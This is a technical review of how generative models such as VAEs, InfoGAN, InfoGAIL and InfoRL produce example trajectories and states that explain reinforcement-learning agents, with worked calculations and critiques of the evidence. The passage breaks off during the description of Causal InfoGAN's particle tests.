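# Generative models that explain reinforcement-learning agents through example trajectories and reconstructed states

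## Background: agents, environments and generative models

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a robot arm, observes a situation, chooses an action and learns from reward. Since 2017 several groups have tried to explain agents with generative models, which are trained on data and can produce new items resembling it. These models supply examples for a person to look at, such as different ways of doing the task, a sequence of states, or a game image altered so that the agent would act differently.

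*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers, with 2024 as the cutoff year. Only five explain an action by showing a nearby state in which the agent would have acted otherwise, and three of those use a generative adversarial network, a type of generator described later in this section. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied such methods only in simplified environments like Atari games and Gridworld, a board of squares.

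### Agents and environments

In a simplified version of the Atari game Space Invaders, a ship moves along the bottom of the screen beneath three barriers while enemies approach and fire. The state s is what the agent observes at one moment, here the image on the screen. The action a is left, right, shoot or stay. After each action the game returns a numerical reward, such as 10 points for a hit and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the total reward over the whole game, usually counting later rewards slightly less than immediate ones. Moving under a barrier earns no reward, but it can be the best action because a ship that survives can keep scoring.

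The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. When a shot is falling towards the ship, a decent policy might give left a probability of 0.8, right 0.15, and the other two actions 0.05 between them. The environment dynamics, P(s'|s,a), give the probability that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Retraining the agent changes only π. Making the enemies' shots fall faster changes P, but the agent keeps the same policy until it is retrained.

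A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and its probability multiplies the two functions together at every step:

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the opening state. A recording shows only the outcome of the whole product. Suppose that in twenty recorded games the ship never enters the right-hand third of the screen. The policy may avoid that area, or a fault in the game may stop the ship two-thirds of the way across, whatever the agent does. The two cases look the same on the screen, and a generative model trained on those games would reproduce the pattern without identifying its cause.

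In a tiny game, a person could read the agent's policy from a table with a row for each state. Such a table is impossible when the states are images, because even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has about 10¹²⁰ possible values, so the policy is a neural network instead. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) explains agents of this kind. The early layers of their networks compress the game image into a list of numbers, and the final layer turns that list into a probability for each action. Each weight affects the response in a great many states, and no single weight stands for "dodge the shot", so an engineer could read every weight and still not know when the ship will leave its shelter.

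Most researchers have approached this problem without using examples. Saulières counts 88 works that express the policy in a readable form, such as a decision tree, either from the start or as a substitute for the network. Another 32 use heat maps to mark the pixels in the image that mattered for an action. Heat maps show where the network is sensitive, but not what would have to change there to alter the action. Olson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which heat maps alone could lead people to wrong conclusions about an agent.

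### Explaining by example

An explanation by example shows a person concrete cases of what the agent does and leaves them to generalise. The person needs no technical knowledge, but what they conclude depends heavily on which cases they see and where those cases come from.

The simplest source is a record of runs that the agent has already made. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a policy summary as a fixed number of trajectories, each a stretch of consecutive states with the actions taken in them. Something has to pick the stretches. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of 2018 scores each state by its importance:

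I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If a shot is about to land, moving left might be worth 60 points and staying put only 5, so the state's importance is the difference, 55. When nothing threatens the ship, the actions might all be worth between 60 and 62, which gives an importance of 2. HIGHLIGHTS would show the first state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such measures favour extreme behaviour, meaning states where the agent risks doing very badly compared with its best action. A viewer may learn how the ship escapes danger but very little about what it does for most of the game.

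Everything in a recording actually happened, so its examples are known to be possible, but it contains only the situations that came up. With a simulator, an explainer can also start new runs from a chosen state. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) simulates the trained policy from the current state, simulates a second policy that represents the user's "why not do this instead?", and contrasts the consequences. When the dynamics involve chance, repeated runs from the same state can differ, so a single run is weak evidence about either policy. Frost and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), steered agents into varied states that the agents had not seen before and let users watch what followed. In both cases the simulator supplies the dynamics, so the examples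 are only as trustworthy as the simulator. Both methods also require a simulator that can be put into the state of interest.

Once trained, a generative model needs neither. It learns from recorded runs and can then build new states or trajectories on demand. Olson and colleagues cite this ability to produce unseen instances as its attraction. In the ship example, the model could generate a screen with two shots converging on the ship when the recordings only contain one. It could also generate a counterfactual state, such as the current screen with one enemy removed so that the agent would move right instead of left. Another possibility is a screen predicted by a world model, a learned model of how the environment changes after an action, as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025).

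The same freedom lets the generator produce cases that could not occur. Saulières reproduces an example from the maze game Ms PacMan. The task was to alter a frame so that the agent would move left rather than right, but the altered frame contains no Ms PacMan. A viewer can learn little from it about when the agent turns left in an actual game.

Ghadirzadeh, Poklukar and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Evaluation of Deep Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Generative Models*, faced the same tension in robotics, where they generated sequences of motor commands for shooting a hockey puck and throwing a basketball. They wanted a model that covers the whole range of its training data without generating invalid movements, and they measured these two properties separately, as recall and precision. Precision is high when generated items resemble real ones, and recall is the fraction of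 the real distribution that the generator covers. A generator that only ever produced one flawless Space Invaders screen would have high precision but very low recall, and it would explain little about an agent because it would show only one situation.

### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks that train together. The encoder E compresses a state s into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder G rebuilds the state from that code. Training lowers the reconstruction error:

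error = average over s of ‖G(E(s)) − s‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, summed over the pixels. For the game, a code of perhaps ten numbers would have to represent the ship's position, the surviving enemies and any shots in flight. The error weights all pixels equally, which matters for explanation because a small detail can determine the right action. On a screen of 10,000 pixels, a falling shot might cover four, so leaving it out barely increases the error, even though what the ship should do depends on it.

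An autoencoder can produce a new state by decoding a new code, but the result is often garbled. Olson and colleagues explain that this happens because the space of codes has "holes". Training checks the decoder only at codes the encoder has produced, so its output for codes between them can be anything.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, deals with the holes by changing what the encoder outputs. For each input x it now gives a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), normally a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code. Training maximises an objective with two parts:

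E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part, which measures reconstruction, is higher when the decoder p(x|z) assigns more probability to the original input, given a code z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second part is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero only when the two are identical. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed prior p(z), usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Kingma and Welling proved that the whole expression never exceeds log p(x), the log probability that the model assigns to the input, so maximizing the expression raises a lower bound on log p(x).

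For a single code number with mean μ and spread σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). If the encoder outputs mean 0 and spread 1 for every screen, the penalty is zero, but the code carries no information about the screen and reconstruction suffers. If the encoder places one screen in a narrow spot far from the centre, with mean 2 and spread 0.1, the penalty is about 3.81. This placement is worthwhile only if the added precision improves reconstruction by more than that. The penalty therefore draws the distributions for different screens towards the centre, where they overlap. As a result, neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar screens, and a code drawn at random from the prior usually falls in a region covered by the decoder's training.

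When two screens share a region of code space, one with the ship on the left and one with it on the right, a code from that region could represent either screen. The decoder then minimizes expected squared error by producing their average, which shows two half-transparent ships. The prior makes generated states smoother, but it does not guarantee that the game could display them.

### Generative adversarial networks

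A generative adversarial network (GAN) does without the encoder and without pixel-by-pixel comparison. A generator G turns random noise z into an item G(z). A second network, the discriminator D, receives either a real item or a generated one and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is real. The two networks train against each other on one quantity:

min over G, max over D of V(D,G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

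The first term averages over real items x and is high when the discriminator D gives them values near 1. The second term averages over generated items and is high when D gives them values near 0. Training therefore adjusts D to raise V and adjusts G to lower it. G affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing items to which D assigns high values.

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator as the density of real data at x divided by the sum of the real and generated densities there. When the two densities agree everywhere, this ratio is one half for every item, and the discriminator cannot tell real items from generated ones. This is the equilibrium of the ideal game, but real GANs are not guaranteed to reach it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the usual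 conditions for convergence do not hold when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks, and that the training procedures in use are practical methods rather than exact solvers.

Even at the ideal equilibrium, a generator is only partly suited to explanation, because it does no more than match the distribution of the data. If the data are recorded games by one agent, the generator has learned the product of policy and dynamics from the trajectory formula above, and it produces rare situations as rarely as they occurred in play. The explainer needs a control to generate an unusual case on purpose, and a plain GAN has none. The GAN's noise vector may affect the image in entangled ways, so that changing one number moves the ship, recolours a barrier and deletes an enemy at once.

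### InfoGAN and the mutual-information bound

InfoGAN, Chen and colleagues' variant, adds such a control. It splits the generator's input into noise z, for incidental detail, and a small structured part c, for the features that matter. The structured part might be a choice among ten categories or a number between −1 and 1. Because a generator can ignore c and still match the data perfectly, Chen and colleagues added a term that rewards high mutual information between c and the generated item x = G(z,c).

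Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, it is

I(c;x) = H(c) − H(c|x)

or the uncertainty about the code before seeing the item, minus what remains afterwards. If the generator ignores c, the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero. The remaining uncertainty H(c|x) is hard to compute, since it depends on P(c|x), the true probability of each code given the finished item, and nobody can easily invert a large neural network to find that. InfoGAN therefore trains a further network, Q(c|x), to guess the code from the item. Its guesses may be poor, but they still yield a lower bound.

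The derivation takes three steps. By definition, −H(c|x) is the average of log P(c|x) over codes and the items generated from them. Next, split the logarithm in two: log P(c|x) = log Q(c|x) + log[P(c|x)/Q(c|x)]. For any given item, the average of the last piece over the true distribution of codes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is never negative. Dropping it can only make the total smaller, which leaves

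I(c;x) ≥ E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c)

The average on the right can be estimated without drawing codes from the unknown P(c|x). Drawing a code first and generating an item from it, as the generator already does, gives each pair of code and item the same probability as drawing the item first and then a code from P(c|x). The training program therefore draws a code, generates an item, passes the item to Q and records the log probability that Q assigns to the code.

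Suppose the designer of a generator for the game allows four equally likely codes, in the hope that each will come to stand for a different way of playing. The entropy of the code is log 4 = 1.386 nats, a nat being the unit of information when the logarithms are natural ones. Let Q give 0.9 to its top guess for every item and split the remaining 0.1 evenly, 0.0333 for each of the other three codes. Let it also be calibrated: the top guess is right nine times in ten, and each alternative is right one time in thirty. Then

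E[log Q(c|x)] = 0.9 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.0333 = −0.095 − 0.340 = −0.435

and the bound is 1.386 − 0.435 = 0.951 nats. A reader that always guessed 0.25 for each code would give a bound of zero, and a perfect one would give the full 1.386. Overconfidence costs something as well. If Q put 0.99 on its top guess and was still right only nine times in ten, the bound would fall to 0.807.

The true mutual information may be higher than 0.951. It equals 0.951 if 0.9 and 0.0333 are the true code probabilities for each item. If each item fully determines its code and Q is just a weak network, the true value is 1.386, and the gap is due to Q's inaccuracy.

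The full InfoGAN objective subtracts the bound, times a weight λ, from the GAN's quantity:

min over G and Q, max over D of V(D,G) − λ(E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c))

V keeps the generated items close to the data, while the bracketed term encourages items from which Q can infer the code. λ sets the weight of the bracketed term relative to V. The designer fixes the distribution of the codes in advance, so H(c) is constant, and the bracketed term can increase only if the items reveal more about their codes or Q gets better at inferring them. Chen and colleagues found λ = 1 sufficient for categorical codes. Q adds little computation because it shares most of its layers with the discriminator.

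Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten equally likely codes. The bound on mutual information soon reached 2.30 nats, which is log 10, the maximum for ten codes. An ordinary GAN showed little mutual information when given the same kind of code and a Q network to read it, but no reward for making the code readable. In another run, with one categorical code and two continuous ones, the categories mostly matched digit types even though training used no labels. One continuous code changed the digits' tilt and the other changed their width. These effects remained sensible when the continuous codes were extended to −2 and 2, twice the range used in training.

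That last result may not carry over fully to games, because a ship that moves further right eventually leaves the screen, whereas a digit that leans further is still a digit. A high bound also shows only that Q can recover the code from the generator's output. The objective doesn't require the code to represent a strategy, or anything else a person would care about. In the game, four codes that produced four slightly different barrier colours would reach the maximum of 1.386, provided the screens passed the discriminator.

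We also can't infer much about real data from the bound, because Q trains only on generated items. Chen and colleagues matched each MNIST category to a digit and got a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate, so the codes transferred well there. *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN* (Kurutach, Tamar and colleagues, 2018) used the same technique on camera images, but its Q classified real images inaccurately, even though it was accurate on generated ones. Anyone using such codes to sort an agent's real runs therefore has to check them on real runs.

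### Realism and faithfulness

A generated example can be judged by two separate standards, realism and faithfulness. Realism is how much the example looks like something the environment could produce; some papers, such as Olson and colleagues', call this fidelity. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the agent would do or what the agent responds to. The GAN and VAE objectives encourage realism but don't include the policy, so faithfulness has to come from the data or from an extra term that uses the agent's network.

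Suppose the agent is moving left and shooting, and a generator produces a screen with the caption "here it would have moved right". The screen might look flawless, with only the leftmost enemy removed, and show a position that a player could reach. If the policy network still assigns a probability of 0.85 to moving left when given this image, the image is realistic but unfaithful. This is the more dangerous kind of error because the image's appearance doesn't reveal it. In another version, the enemy is a grey smear and half the ship is missing, which would never happen in a run of the game, but the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to moving right. This image is faithful but unrealistic. It shows how the network really responds, which an engineer looking for odd sensitivities might want to know, but it is almost useless to a player who wants to predict the agent's next game.

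Realism and faithfulness require different checks. Researchers can test the realism of single images by asking people to tell generated screens from real ones, or by comparing large samples of each with measures such as precision and recall. To test faithfulness, they need to run the generated state through the agent's policy and look at the resulting action. Both standards are harder to meet for trajectories, because the dynamics must allow every transition and the policy must choose every action. If each action in a generated sequence independently had a 95 per cent chance of matching the agent's choice, a sequence of thirty steps would match throughout only about 21 per cent of the time.

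## 2017 to 2019: latent codes that produce different near-optimal ways of doing a task

A generator of whole trajectories must model both the agent's choices and the environment's responses accurately. In 2017 two groups avoided modeling the environment by using the policy itself as the generator. Their policy, π(a|s,c), takes the state and a latent code c as input and acts in a simulator. The simulator supplies the dynamics, so every trajectory is possible in the simulated environment. InfoGAN's mutual-information term trains the policy to behave differently under different codes.

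### Codes that separate mixed demonstrations

Both groups worked on imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of experts doing the task instead of from a reward. The recordings often mix different ways of doing the task. For example, some drivers overtake on the left and others on the right, and a policy that imitates their average may do neither properly.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL a discriminator D learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. Training can't pass gradients through the simulator, so the policy learns by reinforcement learning, with D's output as its reward signal. InfoGAIL adds the code and a network Q that guesses the code:

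min over π and Q, max over D of E_policy[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁L(π,Q) − λ₂H(π)

Here D is high for the policy's state-action pairs, the reverse of the usual GAN convention. L(π,Q) is InfoGAN's lower bound, applied to the mutual information between codes and trajectories, and H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions. Strictly, Q should take a whole trajectory as input, but Li and colleagues give it one state-action pair at a time because whole trajectories of images would require too much computation. The code stays fixed during each run, so it can select a strategy and not just a single action.

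The simplest test of InfoGAIL used a point moving across a plane at constant speed. The policy saw the point's last five positions and chose a direction. The unlabelled demonstrations mixed three kinds of roughly circular path. Given a code with three values, InfoGAIL reproduced one kind of path per value. Plain GAIL drew circles but did not separate the three kinds. Behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, drifted off the paths as its errors accumulated.

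Li and colleagues then used a racing simulator in which the policy took camera images as input. They had 80 human demonstrations of 100 frames each, and a code with two values. In the turning task, the policy learned to take the inside lane for one value and the outside lane for the other. In the passing task, it learned to pass on the right for one value and on the left for the other. GAIL without a code passed on the right and then swerved left. Its discriminator scores each state-action pair separately, so a policy can match most of the pairs without reproducing a whole manoeuvre.

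Li and colleagues ran Q on the human drivers' own data, an important check because InfoGAN's codes did not always transfer from generated items to real ones. For passing, Q assigned 81.9 per cent of the state-action pairs to the correct manoeuvre, compared with 55.4 per cent for K-means clustering and 50 per cent for chance. A convolutional network trained on labels reached 90.8 per cent. The codes therefore described a real division among the human demonstrations. The paper also reports that its policy drove slightly further than the human expert, an average distance of 1,227 against 1,204, but those runs used no latent code, so they are not evidence for the codes.

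Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived nearly the same objective differently. They wanted a policy whose actions vary widely when the code, which they call the intention, is unspecified, but narrow to one behaviour when it is specified. The difference between the entropy of the actions without the code and with it, H(a|s) − H(a|s,c), is the mutual information between code and action in a given state. Their demonstrations were shuffled state-action pairs.

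One data set mixed the behaviour of three trained agents, which made a two-legged walker run forwards, run backwards and jump, respectively. A three-valued code recovered all three behaviours at close to the original performance, but without the mutual-information term every code value produced jumping. A humanoid robot learned to run forwards and balance nearly as well as the agents it imitated, but ran backwards less well. In a third task, a two-jointed arm had to reach one of four targets. It reached all four with a four-valued categorical code, but only two with a continuous code. The number of behaviours a viewer sees therefore depends partly on the type of code the designer chose. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that InfoGAIL's codes carry no labels and that the user specifies only the number of behaviour modes.

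The most instructive of these experiments for explaining agents had a single target, which the expert always reached in the same way. Hausman and colleagues thinned out the demonstrations to leave the policy some freedom and gave it a code with two values. The policy learned two different routes, but the difference came from the mutual-information term, not from two habits of the expert.

### InfoRL

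Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri (2019), in *InfoRL*, did without demonstrations. Their policy learns from the environment's reward, and the code is meant to uncover several near-optimal ways of earning it, where a standard algorithm would settle on one. Training starts from a policy network and a second network Q′, both with initial parameters, and repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes from a fixed distribution p(c).
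2. Run the policy in the environment with these codes and record the trajectories.
3. Sample state-action pairs from the trajectories.
4. Update the policy, using R_environment(s,a) + λR_posterior(Q′(s,a), c) as the reward for each pair.
5. Update Q′ to reduce the mean squared error between its prediction and the true code.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy. The update in step 4 uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. R_posterior rewards the policy when Q′ predicts the code well, and λ sets the weight of this reward relative to the task reward. Q′ takes single pairs as input, partly for the same reason as in InfoGAIL and partly because a network that took whole trajectories could give a reward only once per episode, which would slow learning. Squared error fits the InfoGAN bound because the log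 probability under a normal distribution with fixed variance is a negative multiple of the squared error plus a constant. Unlike InfoGAN, InfoRL has no discriminator, because there are no data for the policy to imitate.

A short calculation shows how strongly the policy is pushed to use the code. Let the code be uniform between 0 and 1, and let R_posterior be the negative squared error. If the policy ignores the code, Q′ can do no better than guess 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, about 0.083. If the behaviour reveals the code perfectly, the error is zero, so using the code adds at most 0.083λ per step on average. The gain is largest for codes at the ends of the range, up to 0.25λ, because a guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 there. Suppose λ is 1 and a robot gets 0.3 less reward per step in every direction but one. It then does best to walk in the favoured direction whatever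 the code, or to signal the code in a way that loses less reward, such as twitching one leg.

The experiments avoided this conflict, because Hayat and colleagues rewrote the rewards so that many behaviours tie. The standard task for the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, rewards speed along the x-axis. In the new version the reward at step i is

‖posᵢ − posᵢ₋₁‖ / dt if the ant has moved further from the origin, and 0 otherwise

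where pos is the ant's position and dt the length of a time step. Every direction away from the origin now pays equally. For a two-legged walker and a humanoid, the original reward rose with forward speed. The new one pays 1 for any step longer than a threshold and 0 for anything shorter, so a brisk walk and a sprint earn the same. For a robot arm that has to move its tip to a goal, Hayat and colleagues created versions with two, three and four equally rewarded goals.

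In training, the ant, walker and humanoid each received one continuous code drawn from between 0 and 1. Hayat and colleagues then tested values from −0.25 to 1.25 in steps of 0.05, which went beyond the training range, and ran 10 episodes for each. Changing the code changed the ant's direction and the speed of the walker and humanoid. In further ant runs, they raised the code by 0.05 every 50 steps within an episode. The arm received a categorical code with as many values as there were goals. Over 100 episodes per value, different values clearly led the arm to finish near different goals.

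These results show that the code controls the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the method can discover variation researchers don't already expect. Hayat and colleagues rewrote the reward so that every direction earned the same amount, then supplied a single continuous code, so they already knew what the variation would probably be. Setting the number of categories equal to the number of goals also told the model how many behaviours to find. They plotted direction, speed and final goal against the code, but not total reward, so for the walking robots the claim that each behaviour is near-optimal rests mostly on the design of the rewards.

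In most tasks, some solutions earn more reward than others. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) examined a simulated robot task with 24 distinct solutions of unequal length. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on 20 of the 24. Further training on the task reward alone left between one and about six solutions at that level, depending on the training method. Adding a mutual-information reward much like InfoRL's left between seven and ten. The added reward helps, but latent codes learned when solutions earn unequal rewards are still likely to miss some that work well.

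### Does a menu of behaviours explain an agent?

Hayat and colleagues put "interpretable" in the title of their InfoRL paper. They claim that InfoRL lets an agent choose among equally good ways of doing a task, gives a better understanding of how to do the task, and is a step towards understanding how a reinforcement-learning algorithm works towards a goal.

The last claim is the hardest to defend, because InfoRL trains a new policy from scratch without using the agent that somebody wants to understand. Suppose an engineer has an ant robot that always walks north-east. InfoRL would produce a different ant, which walks in whatever direction the code selects. Its trajectories would be realistic, since the simulator produced them, and faithful to the new policy, since that policy chose the actions. The engineer would learn from them that the reward did not require walking north-east. But the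 old robot's habit might come from an accident of early training, and InfoRL's output would provide no evidence about that.

Even if one of the codes reproduced the old robot's path exactly, that would not show that the two policies work the same way. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies that behave identically but differ in their internal representations. Two ants on the same path could be responding to different features of the scene, and their paths might diverge as soon as the scene changed.

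A code can be readable without producing a visible difference in behavior. Q′ takes the action as an input, so the policy can make the code readable through movements that hardly affect the outcome. Longhini and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with spare joints, which can move its joints differently while its hand follows nearly the same path. They read the code from the states visited instead. The plots of direction and speed show that InfoRL's codes did produce visible differences in those environments, but the objective alone does not guarantee this.

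Still, the other two claims can be reasonably defended, because some users need to understand the task rather than a particular agent. A person choosing a robot for a crowded corridor, for example, may not care why some earlier agent ran. They want to know whether a slow walk would do the job, and they can see that directly in a row of videos ordered from slow to fast.

Hayat and colleagues report no test of whether the videos help people. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of learning robot skills from human preferences, examined how different two policies must be before people can judge between them. Participants watched a reference video and two candidate videos of a robot, then said which candidate was closer to the reference or that they couldn't decide. The 105 questions drew on 25 policies that differed in body height and body angle, and the instructions told participants to compare those two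 features. InfoRL's users would have no such instructions, so a test could check whether neighbouring codes look the same to them.

### Scoring the generator

Ghadirzadeh and colleagues trained robots to shoot hockey pucks and throw basketballs, and measured the quality of the latent codes without human inspection. Their generator turns two, three or six latent numbers into a complete motion, which consists of commands for seven joints over 69 time steps for hockey or 78 for basketball. A separate policy sees the target and picks the latent numbers. The team made 40,000 training motions per task by guiding the robot by hand a few times and adding random variation. For each task, they trained nine VAEs and nine InfoGANs and examined which properties of a generator were associated with good shooting later.

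Precision is the share of generated motions that fall inside at least one sphere drawn around a real motion. Each sphere's radius is the distance from that real motion to its third-nearest real neighbour. Recall is calculated the same way with the roles of real and generated motions swapped, so it is the share of real motions that fall inside spheres drawn around generated ones. Each comparison used 15,000 motions of each kind.

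Their third score concerns disentanglement, the degree to which each latent number controls one separate aspect of the motion. Suppose one number sets how far the puck travels. If it is held constant while the others vary, the motions should remain valid but cover only a small part of the range, which means high precision and low recall. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues fixed one number at five values in turn, generated 10,000 motions for each value, and compared the pooled 50,000 with 50,000 unrestricted motions from the same generator. The score is

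δ = precision − recall

This difference was 0.979 − 0.012 = 0.967 for the most disentangled number in one hockey VAE, but only 1.000 − 0.989 = 0.011 for the most disentangled number in one basketball InfoGAN. Fixing the InfoGAN's number barely reduced the variety of motions, so it had almost no control over them.

Across all 36 generators, recall correlated most strongly with the reward that the policy later achieved (0.65), followed by the best disentanglement score (0.54) and precision (0.48). The three basketball InfoGANs with the heaviest weight on readable codes (λ = 3.5) had especially low recall and missed the basket by 1.0 to 1.3 metres, while the best InfoGAN missed by 0.25 metres and the best VAEs by 0.08. The sample is small, but pushing for readability may reduce coverage. That should worry anyone who wants to explain agents with such codes, because a viewer cannot notice the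 motions that the generator never produces.

None of the scores measures whether a person understands the codes. They measure distances between long lists of joint commands, so a latent number can score well if it confines the robot to a narrow family of motions, even if nobody could name or recognise those motions. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues say they generally can't tell whether two latent numbers control the same aspect of the outcome without executing the motions. The shooting results show that a learning algorithm can use the codes. An experimenter could test whether people can use them too by showing them where the puck goes for a few settings and asking them to predict where it will go for a new one.

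### Attaching meaning to the codes

Much of the later work uses latent codes to produce variety for training, with explanation as a secondary aim at most. DIAYN, a skill-discovery method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drops the task reward and rewards an agent for visiting states from which a network can identify its skill. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) combines task success with mutual information to generate varied, successful robot trajectories as training data. *UpSkill* (2026) traces the approach from InfoGAN through InfoGAIL and applies it to language models, where the codes select different ways of answering.

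A few groups have tried to give the codes meanings that people can use. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, assign known motions, such as walking or punching, to separate directions in the code space before letting a simulated humanoid discover variations on them. A user who knows the reference motion therefore has some idea of what a nearby code will do. *Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to describe and label each segment of a demonstration. When the task is throwing away rubbish, for example, the model describes one segment as "grasp the rubbish" and labels it "grasp". *TacStyle* (2026) links verbal requests to a code for a single preference, such as how firmly a robot wipes, but a language model generated the requests used in its evaluation,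 and the paper lists the lack of real user studies as a limitation. *BFM-Zero* (2025) has even weaker evidence for calling the latent space of its humanoid controller interpretable, namely that similar motions cluster in a plot and codes halfway between two motions produce sensible intermediate ones.

All of these methods organise what a new policy learns. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with existing behaviour, recorded from partly trained agents. They compress stretches of states and actions using a variant of the VAE with a fixed list of possible codes, then cluster codes that are similar or often follow one another. They train a small model to imitate the behaviour in each cluster. To explain an action by a policy trained on the same recordings, they find the model whose prediction is closest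 to that action and name its cluster.

Rishav and colleagues list ten clusters for the submarine game Seaquest, with descriptions such as "Moving left" and "Filling oxygen". Three of the ten are described as "exploration variety", which would not help a viewer much. They concede that some clusters are hard to interpret by eye, and they tuned a clustering parameter to make the result more readable. They illustrate the attributions with examples but did not test with people whether the labels are right or useful.

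Longhini and colleagues come closest to applying InfoRL's method to an existing agent. They freeze a trained policy that generates each action from random noise, then train a second network to choose the noise according to a code. The reward is high when a third network can identify the code from the state that follows. In a navigation test with four code values, they applied this to policies trained on demonstrations with one, two or four goals. The estimated mutual information was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 nats respectively. Perfect separation of two behaviours would give 0.69 and of four behaviours 1.39, so the estimates are in the right order but somewhat low. The zero is the most encouraging result because, unlike in Hausman and colleagues' single-target experiment, the codes did not produce a second behaviour for a policy that had only one.

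The method works only for policies that take noise as an input, and it is meant to preserve variety during further training. If it were used to explain an agent, its trajectories would show what the agent can do but not how often the agent does it, because the second network selects the noise that the policy normally draws at random.

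## 2018 to 2019: generated walkthroughs, and why explaining the environment is not explaining the policy

InfoRL and the imitation methods before it ran a policy in a simulator, which supplied every next state. In 2018 Kurutach and colleagues introduced Causal InfoGAN, which uses neither a policy nor a simulator. It takes an image of the current situation and an image of the desired one, and generates a series of images, called a walkthrough, leading from one to the other. A walkthrough does not necessarily show how any agent does the task, because the training data need not contain an agent that was trying to do it.

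### How Causal InfoGAN builds a walkthrough

Causal InfoGAN trains on pairs of states (s, s') recorded a short time apart. An ordinary GAN could learn to generate such pairs from noise, but its noise vector would be little help in finding a route between two distant images. Causal InfoGAN therefore adds a small latent world in which planning is easy. A latent state c, drawn from a fixed prior, corresponds to the first image. A learned transition function T(c'|c) gives the probability of each next latent state c'. The generator turns c, c' and some noise into a pair of images, and the discriminator judges the pair as a whole. As in InfoGAN, an extra term rewards mutual information, this time between the two latent states and the two images:

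min over G and T, max over D of V(D,G) − λ I(c,c'; s,s')

Training replaces the mutual information with InfoGAN's lower bound, which requires a network Q to infer the latent states from the images. Mutual information does not depend on how the codes are labelled, so code 3 could mean a straight rope when it comes first in a pair and a bent rope when it comes second. A planner could not then chain transitions together, because the end of one step would not match the start of the next. Kurutach and colleagues therefore apply the same Q to each image separately, so that a code has the same meaning in both positions.

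After training, the method produces a walkthrough in three steps:

1. Encode the start and goal images as latent states. For real images, where Q was unreliable, the program searches for the latent state whose generated image is closest pixel by pixel.
2. Plan a path between the two latent states.
3. Decode the path by giving the generator each pair of neighbouring latent states, with the same noise throughout, and keeping the first image of each generated pair.

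The planning step depends on the type of latent state. If the states are discrete, the program treats every transition with a probability above a small threshold as possible, and a standard shortest-path algorithm searches the resulting network. If they are continuous, T adds to c a small random shift drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and training penalises large shifts. Short steps along a straight line between two latent states are then likely transitions, so the planner can use that line as its path.

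None of this uses a reward. The recordings included the actions taken, but Kurutach and colleagues left them out because a walkthrough requires only states.

### Tests on a particle and a rope

The simplest tests used a particle moving at random around a walled square, with its coordinates as the state. In the tunnels task, a wall separates an upper room from a lower one, and a narrow tunnel joins the left and right halves of each room. In the door-key task, the particle can pass between two rooms only after picking up a key, and the state also includes a 1 if the particle has the key and a 0 if not. A rescaled version uses 0.1 instead of 1.

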